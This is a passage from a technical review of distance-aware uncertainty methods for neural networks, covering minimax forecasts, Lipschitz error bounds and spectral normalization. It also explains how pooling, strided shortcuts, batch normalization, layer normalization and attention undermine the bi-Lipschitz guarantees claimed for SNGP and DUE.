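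With ten classes, equal probabilities give a penalty of 0.9 whatever the label is. Any other forecast gives some class less than 10%, and the penalty exceeds 0.9 if that class is the true label. For example, a forecast of 90% for one class, with the rest spread evenly, has a penalty of only 0.01 if it is right but 1.79 if it is wrong. Equal probabilities are therefore the only forecast that minimizes the worst-case penalty on unfamiliar inputs, and the proof extends to a broad family of penalties that includes the logarithmic score.

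The optimal forecast averages the predictions for inputs inside and outside the familiar domain, weighted by the probability of each case. If an input has an 80% chance of belonging to the familiar domain, and a class gets a probability of 95% from the model inside that domain and 10% outside it, the forecast for that class is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 78%.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that nature is an adversary. The 90% forecast has a lower average penalty than equal probabilities whenever it is right more than half the time. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the problem in a footnote, noting that a network that has learned the class "truck" can sensibly give a confident answer of "truck" for a photograph of a pickup truck. They consider the adversarial assumption more suitable for a case like cancer prognosis, where the wrong class could mean a completely different treatment.

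The optimal forecast in this result requires the probability that an input belongs to the familiar domain, but the proof does not use a metric. Liu and colleagues infer that a model needs a good notion of distance to estimate this probability, and describe distance awareness as a necessary condition. But a density model or a classifier trained to recognise unfamiliar inputs could also estimate it. The minimax argument is a good reason to be cautious on unfamiliar inputs when errors have serious consequences, but it does not show that caution should increase with pixel distance or that the extractor has to be bi-Lipschitz.

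### Bounding the error itself

Another approach makes assumptions about the target function. Suppose the target function and the trained network both have an upper Lipschitz constant of at most M, and the network matches the training labels. At a distance d from a training example, each function has changed by at most M·d, so the two differ by at most 2·M·d, plus an allowance for label noise. If M = 10, the nearest training example is 0.2 away and the labels are noise-free, the error is at most 4. The bound rises with distance in the input space and needs no lower Lipschitz constant, so it holds even if features collapse.

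*Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* extends this simple bound to a more detailed one for K-DAREK, a network that combines spectrally normalized layers with splines (curves made of polynomial pieces). The guarantee holds only if M is large enough, and in practice one has to estimate M from the training data. In a test on a noisy cosine curve, the true value fell outside the bound 1.5% of the time with the full estimate of M, 6.6% with half that estimate and 44.5% with a tenth.

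The same paper tests the models on five one-dimensional functions, each with a bump of height 10 in the middle, where all the training data had been removed. K-DAREK's bounds contained the target everywhere in the gap, while SNGP's intervals missed it at 64% to 79% of points and DUE's at 54% to 98%. But K-DAREK's bounds were very wide, extending on average 7 to 37 units on either side of the prediction. An exact Gaussian process's intervals extended only 0.6 to 2.5 units, yet they contained the target everywhere on four of the functions and missed it at 7.5% of points on the fifth. The paper also reports that none of the models recovered the bump, which is hard to reconcile with such narrow intervals containing it, so the Gaussian process figures should be treated with caution. K-DAREK's bounds could also fail if the training data showed no sign of a feature and the estimate of M was therefore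 too low.

For image classifiers, the simple bound quickly becomes useless. If the correct probability of a class can change from 0 to 1 between two images 5 units apart, M is at least 0.2, and the bound exceeds 1 when the nearest training image is more than 2.5 units away.

Splines allow tighter bounds if the target's higher derivatives are also limited. DAREK, the earlier method of Ataei and colleagues, uses this idea. For example, if a straight line joins neighbouring training points at 0 and 1, and the target's second derivative is at most 2 in magnitude, the error at x between them is at most |x(x − 1)|. The bound is zero at both points and 0.25 halfway between them.

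The difficulty arises when the input has more than one dimension, because DAREK treats each coordinate separately. *Draining Fictitious Knots* (Ataei, Khojasteh and Dhiman, 2026) gives the example of training points at (−1, 0) and (1, 2). The interpolation bound is zero at both points, but also at (−1, 2) and (1, 0), since each of their coordinates occurs somewhere in the training data. These two extra points are each 2 units from the nearest training example, and the data do not determine the target's value at either. With m training points in n dimensions, the bound can be zero at m^n points, only m of which are training points. One of the two error terms in K-DAREK also uses the nearest training value for each coordinate separately, so it is zero at the same points.

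The correction in the 2026 paper adds a term that grows with distance from the nearest real training point. It raised the share of sampled points where uncertainty increases away from the data from about 85% to 98–99%, similar to the share for a Gaussian process. Ataei and colleagues describe the correction as a practical heuristic and leave to future work bounds that treat all coordinates jointly.

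## How spectral normalization is computed and applied

To keep a branch contractive, training has to limit the spectral norm of each of its layers, and these norms change whenever the weights do. Computing all the singular values of every layer after each update is usually too slow, so spectral normalization estimates only the largest one in each layer and uses it to rescale the weights. *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method for training image generators, to limit how steeply the discriminator's output could change. The discriminator is a second network, trained against the generator, that tries to tell generated images from real ones.

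### The algorithm

Each layer has a weight matrix W, and Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. Before training, each layer also gets a random vector u of length 1. At every training step, the algorithm does the following for each layer:

1. Compute Wᵀu and divide it by its length to get v.
2. Compute Wv. Its length is the estimate σ̂ of the spectral norm.
3. Divide Wv by its length and store the result as the new u.
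4. Rescale the weights using σ̂.
5. Run a batch of training examples through the rescaled network and update W by gradient descent.

Steps 1 to 3 are one round of power iteration, a standard method. Suppose W sends (a, b) to (3a, 2b), so its singular values are 3 and 2 and its spectral norm is 3. If u starts at (0.71, 0.71), step 1 gives (2.12, 1.41), because W is its own transpose, and dividing by the length gives v = (0.83, 0.55). Then Wv is (2.50, 1.11), which has length 2.73. The table continues the calculation with W held fixed. Its last column gives the layer's true norm if step 4 multiplies the weights by 0.9/σ̂, which is intended to bring the norm down to 0.9.

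| Iteration | v | Estimate σ̂ | True norm after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.83, 0.55) | 2.73 | 0.988 |
| 2 | (0.96, 0.28) | 2.93 | 0.921 |
| 3 | (0.99, 0.13) | 2.99 | 0.904 |

Each multiplication stretches the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 2, so the vector turns towards the direction that W stretches most. The estimate approaches 3 from below because it is the stretch of one unit vector, while the spectral norm is the largest stretch of any unit vector. Dividing the weights by an underestimate leaves them too large, so a normalized layer can exceed its bound.

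Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018) point out in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* that power iteration converges slowly when the two largest singular values are almost equal. This alone causes little error in the estimate, because if those values are 3 and 2.99, any mixture of the two directions gives at least 2.99. The estimate is much worse when u has only a tiny component in the top direction, as a random vector in a large layer typically does.

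### Why one iteration per step is usually enough

Suppose a layer has 1,000 singular values, one equal to 3 and the others equal to 2, and u starts with equal components in all 1,000 directions. The first estimate of the largest singular value is 2.00, the fifth is 2.64 and the seventh is 2.98. If the algorithm drew a new random u at every training step and ran only one iteration, it would leave this layer about 50% above its bound.

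Storing u avoids the problem because gradient descent changes the weights only slightly at each step. The old u is therefore a good starting point for the new weights, and the iterations accumulate over training. Miyato and colleagues found that one iteration per step was sufficient. When they trained a discriminator on CIFAR-10, the layers' norms mostly stayed within 0.05 of the target of 1, although two of the seven convolutional layers were off by more than 0.1 early in training.

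Setting the bound c below 1 leaves room for such errors. If the true norm is σ and the estimate is σ̂, rescaling gives a norm of c·σ/σ̂, which is below 1 as long as σ̂ is greater than c·σ. The layer remains contractive if the estimate is less than 10% too low with c = 0.9, or less than 1% too low with c = 0.99.

### Two rules for rescaling

Miyato and colleagues always divide the weights by σ̂, which gives every layer an estimated norm of 1. The SNGP rule stated by Liu and colleagues multiplies the weights by c/σ̂ if σ̂ is greater than c and otherwise leaves them unchanged. Behrmann and colleagues had already used this rule with c below 1, and Gouk and colleagues write it as division by the larger of 1 and σ̂/c.

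The rules differ most for layers with small weights. With c = 0.9 and accurate estimates, the original rule rescales layers of norm 3 and norm 0.2 to norm 1, while SNGP's rule reduces the first to 0.9 and leaves the second unchanged. Small weights in a residual branch help to preserve distances, but the original rule prevents layers from becoming small because it always divides by the norm. It also sets the bound on the branch constant α to 1, which is too high to guarantee a positive lower constant.

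*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2021) prints a formula that divides the weights by c times their spectral norm. With c = 6, this would give every layer a norm of 1/6, whereas SNGP's rule allows norms up to 6. Raising c would therefore tighten the constraint under the printed formula, but it loosens the constraint in SNGP.

Implementations also differ in what they store. Gouk and colleagues overwrite the weights with rescaled ones after each update. Miyato and colleagues keep the original W, use a rescaled copy to make predictions, and include the division when they compute the gradient. Doubling W also doubles σ̂ and leaves the copy unchanged, so scaling up W does not improve the fit. *Invertible ResNets for Inverse Imaging Problems* (2024) also rescales the weights just before each convolution, so that the optimiser's steps do not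 conflict with the constraint.

### The norm of a convolution

Most layers in an image network are convolutions. A convolution computes each output value from a small patch of the input, such as 3 × 3 pixels, and uses the same weights, called the kernel, at every position. If each pixel has 64 numbers (channels) before and after the layer, the kernel has 3 × 3 × 64 × 64 = 36,864 weights. For a 32 × 32 image, the matrix that describes the whole convolution is 65,536 × 65,536, with about 4.3 billion entries. The Lipschitz bound depends on the spectral norm of this matrix.

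As a shortcut, Miyato and colleagues rearrange the kernel into a matrix with one row per output channel, here 64 × 576, and run power iteration on that. The norm of this smaller matrix limits how much the layer can stretch a single patch, but the layer can stretch a whole image more because patches overlap. For example, a one-channel 3 × 3 kernel whose weights are all 1/3 becomes a single row with norm 1. But if every pixel of an image has the same value, each output away from the edges is 9 × 1/3 = 3 times that value. The norm of the convolution is 3 if the image wraps round at its edges, and 2.98 if the layer pads a 32 × 32 image with zeros.

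For a 3 × 3 kernel, the true norm lies between the rearranged norm, R, and 3R. It is at least R because the convolution stretches some image that is zero outside a single patch by at least that factor. It is at most 3R because each input value belongs to at most nine 3 × 3 patches, so the squared lengths of all the patches add up to at most nine times the squared length of the image, and the output is at most 3R times as long as the input. A 3 × 3 layer that this shortcut normalizes to 1 therefore has a true norm between 1 and 3, even when the estimate of R is perfect. For a 5 × 5 kernel, the upper limit is 5. For fully connected layers and 1 × 1 kernels, the two norms are equal, which is why van Amersfoort and colleagues, in DUE, describe the method as exact for those layers.

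The factor by which the two norms differ depends on the weights. It is 3 for the kernel above, but 1 for a kernel with a single nonzero weight, which only shifts and scales the image. Miyato and colleagues acknowledge the discrepancy in a footnote but treat the factor as predetermined. Gouk and colleagues compared the two norms for randomly chosen single-filter kernels and found them very different in every case.

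### Power iteration on the whole operation

Power iteration needs only the products of the large matrix with vectors, not the matrix itself. Running the convolution on an image-sized array gives Wv. The transposed convolution, which training already uses to backpropagate gradients through the layer, gives Wᵀu. Gouk and colleagues use these two operations to run power iteration on the convolution as the network applies it, including its padding and stride (the number of pixels the kernel moves at a time). Each iteration processes one array rather than a batch, so they expect only a small increase in running time in most cases.

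Behrmann and colleagues adopted this method for their invertible networks, and van Amersfoort and colleagues use their implementation in DUE. In Behrmann and colleagues' networks, one iteration per step raised the time to process a batch of 128 images and compute the gradients from 0.2 to 0.5 seconds. *On Lipschitz Regularization of Convolutional Layers using Toeplitz Matrix Theory* (2020) describes the training times of power-iteration methods as prohibitive. Training time depends heavily on the number of iterations. One per step is practical, but running many per step to get an accurate value may not be.

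This method estimates the right norm, but the estimate is still a lower bound. *Structure preserving deep learning* (2020) makes the same point about the networks of Behrmann and colleagues, but adds that they found the constraint satisfied in practice. Behrmann and colleagues checked this with an exact calculation after training.

### Exact singular values

Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018), in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, showed how to compute all the singular values of a convolution without building the large matrix. Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies and directions, and a convolution that wraps round at the edges turns each wave into a multiple of itself. For the kernel with nine weights of 1/3, the multiplier is 3 for the constant wave and smaller in magnitude for all the others, so the spectral norm is 3. With m channels, the multiplier for each wave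 is an m × m matrix, and the singular values of the layer are those of all these small matrices together.

The calculation uses a Fourier transform to find the multipliers, followed by one decomposition per wave. A 32 × 32 image with 64 channels requires 1,024 decompositions of 64 × 64 matrices. For an n × n image with m channels, the method takes on the order of n²m²(m + log n) operations, compared with n⁶m³ for the full matrix. For the 32 × 32 image, that is about a million times fewer operations. Sedghi and colleagues give the procedure in two lines of code.

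The theorem assumes a stride of 1 and edges that wrap round, so that the leftmost pixel's left neighbour is the rightmost pixel. Most networks pad the image with zeros instead. *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* (2020) adjusts the wrap-around singular values to approximate those of an ordinary convolution. Adding a row and a column of zeros to the image also stops a 3 × 3 kernel that wraps round from mixing opposite edges, so the wrap-around norm for a 33 × 33 image is a strict upper bound for a zero-padded layer on a 32 × 32 image. The bound also holds for a stride of 2 because, as Smith and colleagues explain, such a layer computes the stride-1 convolution and then discards pixels.

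With exact singular values, we can clip only the large ones, whereas rescaling shrinks them all. But clipping generally spreads a 3 × 3 kernel over the whole image, and cutting it back to 3 × 3 can raise its norm above the limit again. Repeating the two operations would eventually give a 3 × 3 kernel that meets the limit. Sedghi and colleagues ran them once every 100 training steps and found that the norm was often already close to its target, so their method controls the norm well but does not strictly enforce the limit.

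The sources disagree about whether exact methods are practical. Postels and colleagues call their computational complexity prohibitive. Sedghi and colleagues clipped their layers after every step and took 11,004 seconds for 10,000 batches of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 14,490 seconds for clipping the rearranged kernels. At more than a second per batch, this is slow for training, but a single check on a finished network takes negligible time.

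Such a check can also show whether the norm bound has any effect. Sedghi and colleagues trained an ordinary 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 whose convolutions had norms between 2.5 and 2.8, and clipping at 3 made little difference. SNGP's rule with c = 6 would never rescale a layer in that network. The wider networks of Liu and colleagues, who used c = 6 on the same images, may have had larger norms, but we cannot assume that a high bound has any effect.

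### Estimates from above

Guaranteeing a Lipschitz bound requires an estimate of the norm that is never too low. *Fantastic Four* (2019) derives bounds on the singular values of convolutions, and these bounds can be used in gradient-based training. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023) replaces power iteration with a method that approaches the norm from above and converges faster.

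Gram iteration starts from the square root of the sum of the squared entries of a matrix A. This equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it can't be less than the largest one. Each iteration replaces A with AᵀA, which squares every singular value, and taking a root at the end undoes the squaring. The largest singular value soon dominates the sum. For singular values of 3 and 2, the starting value is 3.61, and the next three are 3.14, 3.01 and 3.0003. Dividing by any of these numbers keeps the layer at or below its bound. For convolutions, the method combines this iteration with the wave-by-wave structure that Sedghi and colleagues use.

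*Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba, 2024) gives a bound that does not depend on the size of the image. The bound is a constant times a generalised spectral norm of the kernel, treated as a four-dimensional array. Because that norm is a maximum, an iterative search for it can stop below it, and the result is then no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound.

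*LFA applied to CNNs* (2025) computes all the singular values in time proportional to the problem size, without the logarithmic term in the Fourier method's running time. That term accounts for less than a tenth of the operations in the example with 32 × 32 images and 64 channels, so, judged by operation count, the gain is greatest for large images with few channels.

| Method for a 3 × 3 convolution | Certifies an upper bound? | Main cost |
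|---|---|---|
| Power iteration on the rearranged kernel | No; the true norm can be three times the rearranged norm | Two small matrix products per iteration |
| Exact norm of the rearranged kernel, times 3 | Yes, but up to three times too high | One small decomposition |
| Power iteration on the whole operation (Gouk and colleagues) | No; it approaches the norm from below | One convolution and one transposed convolution per iteration |
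| Fourier method (Sedghi and colleagues) | Yes; exact for wrap-around edges, and a bound for zero padding if run on a larger image | One decomposition per wave |
| Gram iteration (Delattre and colleagues) | Yes | A few matrix products per wave |
| Array norm (Grishina and colleagues) | Yes, if the array norm is accurate | Independent of image size |

SNGP and DUE both rely on power iteration, so they aim for their norm bounds but do not guarantee them. A certified method would make the upper Lipschitz constant reliable, but would not by itself provide a lower one, which depends on the value of c.

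### From layers to a branch

A branch usually contains two or three convolutions, and their norm bounds multiply. With two convolutions at c = 6, the branch may stretch distances by a factor of up to 6 × 6 = 36, so the block has no guaranteed lower constant. If c = 6 applied only to the rearranged 3 × 3 kernels, each convolution could have a norm of 18 and the branch a constant of 324. (Batch normalization, which the next section covers, can multiply the bound by a further factor.)

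A branch is guaranteed to be contractive if the product of its layer norms is below 1. Keeping every norm below 1 is enough, but norms of 1.5 and 0.5 also work because their product is 0.75. If each of k layers has a norm of at most c, the branch bound is α = c^k. Two layers with c = 0.9 give α = 0.81, and twelve such blocks have a guaranteed lower constant of 0.19^12, or about 2 × 10^−9. To reach α = 0.1, the value that gave useful bounds for twelve blocks, c must be about 0.32 with two layers or 0.46 with three.

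Estimation errors multiply too. If both estimates in a two-layer branch are 5% too low, the branch bound is about 11% higher than intended. At c = 0.9, the bound rises from 0.81 to 0.90 and the branch stays contractive, but at c = 0.97 it rises from 0.94 to 1.04 and no longer guarantees contraction.

The product of the layers' norms can also be far larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant. Suppose the first layer sends (a, b) to (6a, 0.1b) and the second sends (a, b) to (0.1a, 6b). Each has a norm of 6, so the product bound is 36. But each layer shrinks the direction that the other stretches, so together they multiply every distance by 0.6. Activation functions between the layers can widen the gap, because ReLU blocks changes wherever its input is negative. *Invertible ResNets for Inverse Imaging Problems* reduces this effect by using soft shrinkage, which moves numbers towards zero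 by a fixed amount and blocks changes only in a small interval around zero.

When the constraint is tight, this slack restricts the branch more than necessary. Scaling both layers in the example down to 0.9 would reduce the branch's actual constant from 0.6 to 0.0135, so a branch that was already contractive would have almost no effect. Behrmann and colleagues' method has to constrain each layer separately, without direct control over the block as a whole, and they list this among its open problems.

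## Network components that remove the guarantee

The theorem assumes that the whole network consists of blocks that compute x + g(x), so keeping every branch contractive is not enough for most image classifiers. These networks also contain layers that shrink the image, rescale features or set negative values to zero. A condition on the weights restores a positive lower constant for some of these layers, but no choice of weights does so for the rest.

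### Fewer features than inputs

Smith and colleagues proved that no map from n-dimensional space to m-dimensional space is bi-Lipschitz if m is smaller than n. They do not consider the result especially new mathematically, but earlier researchers working on distance-aware networks seem to have overlooked it.

A bi-Lipschitz map cannot reduce dimension, because it is continuous and never gives two inputs the same output. Suppose such a map sent the plane to a line. Adding a zero as a second coordinate to each output would give a map from the plane to itself whose outputs all lie on one line. But Brouwer proved in 1911 that if a continuous map from the plane to itself never repeats an output, every output has a small disc of other outputs around it, and a line contains no disc. The same argument works for maps from n dimensions to any smaller number m, with n − m added zeros. It also works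 on any region that contains a small ball, so limiting pixel values to the range from 0 to 1 does not help.

Some pair of different inputs must therefore have identical features, and the two can be far apart. For example, a network might compute one feature from an image with three pixels. As the image brightens gradually from black (0, 0, 0) to white (1, 1, 1), one pixel at a time, the difference between its feature and that of its photographic negative ends at the opposite of its starting value. The difference must be zero somewhere on the way, so the image and its negative have the same feature there. At least two of the three pixels are fully dark or fully bright at that point, so the two images are at least √2 ≈ 1.4 apart.

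The Borsuk–Ulam theorem extends this argument to more features. With 3,072 pixel values and 640 features, the sizes in SNGP's image network, some image always has exactly the same features as its negative, and at least 3,072 − 640 = 2,432 of its pixel values are 0 or 1. The image and its negative are therefore at least √2,432 ≈ 49 apart, close to the maximum of 55.4. This is true of every continuous network of this size, however it was trained. But the image may well look like noise, and the theorem is no reason to expect two photographs to have the same features.

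Smith and colleagues also describe how to move from an input to a distant one with almost the same features. The Jacobian, the matrix of the network's derivatives, gives the effect of a small input change on each feature. With 3,072 inputs and 640 features, its null space, the set of directions that leave the features unchanged to first order, has at least 2,432 dimensions. A step of length ε within this space changes the features by an amount of order ε². After C/ε steps that do not double back, the input has moved a distance of order C, but the features have changed only by order C·ε, which shrinks with the step size.

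For example, let f(a, b) = a² + b² and start at (1, 0). The null direction is always perpendicular to the line from the origin to the current point, and each step of 0.01 along it raises f by exactly 0.0001. After 100 steps, f has risen only from 1 to 1.01, but the point has moved around the origin and is 0.96 from where it began. With 1,000 steps of 0.001, f would rise only to 1.001. On a large network, finding the null space at every step takes too much computation, so Smith and colleagues use a search that needs less.

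### Strided convolutions and pooling

A convolution with stride 2 gives the same result as the same convolution with stride 1 followed by dropping every second sample. For example, a kernel that adds each number to its right-hand neighbour turns (1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 0) into (5, 6, 7, 8, 3) at stride 1 and (5, 7, 3) at stride 2.

Dropping samples has no positive lower constant, since (5, 6, 7, 8, 3) and (5, −90, 7, 300, 3) both become (5, 7, 3). In an image, stride 2 keeps one position in four, so the layer can preserve all the information only if it outputs at least four times as many channels as it receives. Most networks only double the channels, which halves the total number of values. Smoothing the image first changes which inputs share an output, but it does not reduce the loss, because any linear map from n numbers to n/2 sends an n/2-dimensional family of inputs to each output.

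Pooling also removes the guarantee. Average pooling takes the mean of each small window, max pooling takes the largest value, and both then drop samples. Information can be lost even before samples are dropped, because the mean of neighbouring values turns (1, −1, 1, −1) into zeros, and the maximum is 3 for both (3, 1) and (3, 2). Smith and colleagues therefore go too far when they at one point call the step before dropping samples distance-preserving. Pooling layers have no weights to constrain, so the designer has to replace them, for instance with a layer that moves the pixels of each window into separate channels.

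Global average pooling, which comes at the end of many image networks, replaces each channel's grid with its average. Rearranging the values in an 8 × 8 grid doesn't change the average. Differences that do change it shrink by a factor of at least 8. Pooling shrinks a uniform change the least, and a change of 1 at all 64 positions has length 8 before pooling and length 1 after.

### Shortcuts with a learned projection

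When a block changes the shape of its input, the shortcut usually applies a learned linear map P to x, so the block computes Px + g(x). In the Wide ResNets described in *Feature Embedding by Template Matching as a ResNet Block* (2022), P is a 1 × 1 convolution, with stride 2 where the resolution falls and stride 1 where only the number of channels changes.

Let s be the smallest factor by which P stretches any difference between inputs. If P has at least as many outputs as inputs, s is its smallest singular value, and otherwise it is 0. The reverse triangle inequality then gives

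|(Px + g(x)) − (Py + g(y))| ≥ (s − α)·|x − y|,

so the condition is that s must exceed the branch constant α. Suppose P sends (a, b) to (2a, 0.5b) and the branch computes (0, −0.5b). Then s and α are both 0.5, and the block outputs (2a, 0), which loses b entirely. Spectral normalization does not enforce this condition, since it shrinks the smallest singular value of P along with the largest.

The condition is easy to meet if only the number of channels grows. Smith and colleagues pad the extra channels with zeros, which preserves every distance, so s = 1. A shortcut that uses a 1 × 1 convolution with stride 2 can never meet the condition, because it uses one position in four and skips the rest, so s = 0. A change confined to the skipped positions can reach the output only through the branch, which shrinks it to at most α times its size. Tightening the norm bound therefore makes the block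 less sensitive to these changes. Smith and colleagues replaced the strided shortcut with a fixed blur followed by downsampling, which keeps coarse differences but still loses fine ones.

### ReLU after the addition, and dropout

The original residual network applies a ReLU after the addition, so each block outputs ReLU(x + g(x)). The block then keeps its lower constant only if x + g(x) is nonnegative for every input that can reach the block. A leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small slope instead of setting them to zero, keeps the constant positive but multiplies it by that slope. With a slope of 0.1, twelve blocks multiply the network's lower constant by 10⁻¹².

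Moving the ReLU into the branch solves the problem. *Data augmentation instead of explicit regularization* (2018) gives the order of layers in a Wide ResNet branch as batch normalization, ReLU and convolution, repeated once, with nothing after the addition. But not every Wide ResNet is built this way. The 22-layer Wide ResNets in *Training Sparse Neural Network by Constraining Synaptic Weight on Unit Lp Sphere* (2021) apply a ReLU after the addition.

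Dropout sets randomly chosen values to zero during training. In a Wide ResNet it sits between the two convolutions of the residual branch, according to *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (2018). Inside a branch it does little harm to the guarantee. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) note in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that zeroing values never increases the distance between two inputs, and that at test time dropout multiplies every value by the probability of keeping it, which is below 1.

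Most current software divides the surviving values by the keep probability during training and does nothing at test time. If dropout removes 30% of values, this multiplies the branch constant by up to 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43 during training, so a bound of 0.81 becomes 1.16. The guarantee then requires α, calculated without dropout, to be below the keep probability. This affects predictions only if dropout stays on at test time, as when Liu and colleagues combine SNGP with Monte Carlo dropout, which averages several passes with different values randomly removed. Dropout on the main path would erase any difference confined to the values it removes.

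### Layer normalization and attention

Liu and colleagues also apply SNGP to BERT, a transformer language model, and recommend norm bounds between 0.95 and 1 for a transformer's fully connected layers. Transformer blocks have skip connections, but they also contain layer normalization and attention, which the norm bounds do not control.

Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a feature vector and divides by √(σ² + ε), where σ² is the variance of its entries and ε is a small constant. It then applies a learned scale and offset to each entry. The vectors (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13) have identical outputs, and (10, 20, 30) has almost the same one. A network that normalizes on the main path after each residual addition, as BERT does, therefore has no positive lower constant. Kim and colleagues suggest replacing the layer with an invertible normalization such as ActNorm, which gives each feature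 a fixed learned scale and offset. ActNorm's lower constant is its smallest scale, which must not be zero.

Many newer transformers put layer normalization inside the residual branch, where only its upper Lipschitz constant matters. Kim and colleagues prove that this constant is finite, with a bound they call loose. For Euclidean distance, differentiating the layer gives an upper bound of max|γ|/√ε. With γ = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁵, this bound is 316, which the layer reaches when all the entries are equal. To guarantee a contractive branch from this bound, the rest of the branch would need a constant below about 0.003. This requirement is far stricter than ordinary inputs need, because the layer stretches small differences by at most 1 when the entries have a standard deviation of 1.

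Kim and colleagues proved that dot-product attention, the standard kind, has no global upper Lipschitz constant for any nonzero weight matrices. Attention takes a sequence of vectors, one per word or image patch, and replaces each with a weighted average of all of them. In dot-product attention, the weights are a softmax of the dot products between the vector and the others.

Their argument is easiest to follow with single numbers in place of vectors. Let the sequence be (0, r, −r), and let the first position weight each number in proportion to the exponential of that number times the first number. Because the first number is 0, the three weights are equal and the first output is the mean, 0. As the first number moves away from 0, this output initially changes at a rate equal to the variance of the sequence plus 1/3, or (2r² + 1)/3. This is 1 for r = 1, 67 for r = 10 and 6,667 for r = 100.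 With r = 100, moving the first number from 0 to 0.01 moves the output from 0 to 57.5. Multiplying the layer by a fixed factor cannot make it contractive, because a large enough r still raises the rate above 1.

Attention has no global Lipschitz constant, but it has a finite one when its inputs are bounded, so most analyses, including *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025), are local. Layer normalization before attention bounds the inputs. With γ = 1 and no offset, it limits a vector of 768 features to a length of about 28. However, Kim and colleagues warn that a finite constant can still be too large to be useful. The bounds in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* and *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) grow with the size of the inputs and the length of the sequence.

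Kim and colleagues instead compute attention weights from squared distances rather than dot products, and use the same learned matrix for both vectors. This L2 attention has a global upper constant that grows no faster than √N·log N for a sequence of length N. Dividing the layer by its bound makes the branch contractive. On a character-level language task, a transformer with eight of these contractive layers had a test loss of 1.079, compared with 1.017 for eight standard layers. Using sixteen contractive layers reduced the loss to 1.029.

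### Batch normalization

Batch normalization is the component that most directly affects spectral normalization in image networks. For each channel, it subtracts a mean, divides by a standard deviation σ, multiplies by a learned scale γ and adds a learned offset. During training, the mean and σ come from the current batch, so an image's output also depends on the other images in the batch. At test time they are fixed running averages, so the layer multiplies each channel by γ/σ and adds a constant. Its upper Lipschitz constant is therefore max|γ/σ| over the channels.

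SNGP applies spectral normalization only to the convolutions, which leaves batch normalization unconstrained. Van Amersfoort and colleagues measured the Lipschitz constants of the batch normalization channels in 15 Wide ResNets trained with a softmax output and no spectral normalization. The constants reached about 12, and 95% of them were above 1. In a branch with two convolutions at c = 6 and two batch normalization layers at 12, the product of the bounds is 6² × 12² = 5,184. The branch's true constant is probably much lower, since few channels are near the maximum.

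DUE also constrains batch normalization. It rescales γ, as it does convolution weights, to keep the layer's Lipschitz constant at or below the norm bound. Van Amersfoort and colleagues also update the running variance more slowly, with a momentum of 0.99, because noise in it can make training unstable. Constraining batch normalization gives the whole network a finite upper constant that the designer can control. It does not restore the lower constant, because DUE sets the norm bound to 3, and a residual branch with four layers at that bound could still have a constant of 3⁴ = 81.

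A residual branch is contractive if the product of its layers' Lipschitz constants, including those of batch normalization, is below 1. Smith and colleagues found networks with this constraint difficult to train because it changes how batch normalization behaves. They moved the batch normalization layers out of the branches and placed them between blocks. Each of these layers multiplies the network's lower Lipschitz constant by its smallest channel scale, |γ/σ|, so no channel's scale should be close to zero.

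**Batch normalization** cancels the scale of a convolution that it directly follows, so bounding the convolution's norm has almost no effect on the function the two compute together. Suppose a channel of the convolution outputs 2, 4, 6 and 8 on four inputs. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 2.24, so the normalized values are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If spectral normalization halves the weights, the outputs become 1, 2, 3 and 4. Their mean and standard deviation also halve, so the normalized values don't change. The cancellation is not quite exact because implementations add a small constant ε to the variance.

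In a Wide ResNet branch, this happens to the first convolution. No batch normalization follows the second within the branch, but the learned scale and offset before it can compensate for its bound. Since ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c, halving the second convolution's weights and doubling the preceding scale and offset leaves the branch's output the same.

If only the convolutions have a norm bound, a branch of this kind can compute essentially the same functions at c = 0.9 as at c = 6 or with no bound. The bound can still affect which of these functions training finds, so it may help in practice, but it does not give the upper limit on α that the theorem needs. Liu and colleagues make a related point in explaining why convolutions need a larger c than fully connected layers. They suspect that batch normalization and dropout rescale a layer's norm in unexpected ways, and that the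 norm estimates for convolutions are imprecise.

### The Wide ResNet used with SNGP

Liu and colleagues' main image experiments use the Wide ResNet-28-10 with c = 6. This strong standard classifier has 36.5 million parameters and a test error of 4.00% on CIFAR-10 in *Wide Residual Networks* (2016). *Whitening and second order optimization both make information in the dataset unusable* (2020) describes the network as a convolution with 16 output channels followed by three groups of four residual blocks, with 160, 320 and 640 channels. The resolution halves between groups, and global average pooling reduces the result to 640 features.

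| Component | Condition for a positive lower constant | Does the network meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution, 3 to 16 channels | Smallest singular value above 0 | Possibly, but nothing enforces it |
| First block of group 1, with a projection from 16 to 160 channels | s above α | Not guaranteed |
| Nine blocks with an unchanged shortcut | α below 1 | Not guaranteed, since the convolutions alone allow 36 and batch normalization has no bound |
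| First blocks of groups 2 and 3, with strided projections | s above α | No, since s = 0 |
| Global average pooling, 40,960 to 640 values | None exists | No |

The theorem therefore covers none of the twelve blocks. Reducing c to 0.9 and constraining batch normalization just as tightly would extend it to the nine blocks with an unchanged shortcut, but not to the rest of the network.

In the audited network, the dimension-reduction theorem makes collapse unavoidable only at global average pooling, which leaves 640 values to represent the image's 3,072 pixel values. Before that step, the first convolution outputs 16,384 values, and the three groups output 163,840, 81,920 and 40,960. The strided blocks lose information about arbitrary arrays, but the arrays they receive are computed from only 3,072 pixel values, so different images could still remain distinct. If the output layer received all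 40,960 values, the theorem would no longer apply, but the other problems in the table would remain.

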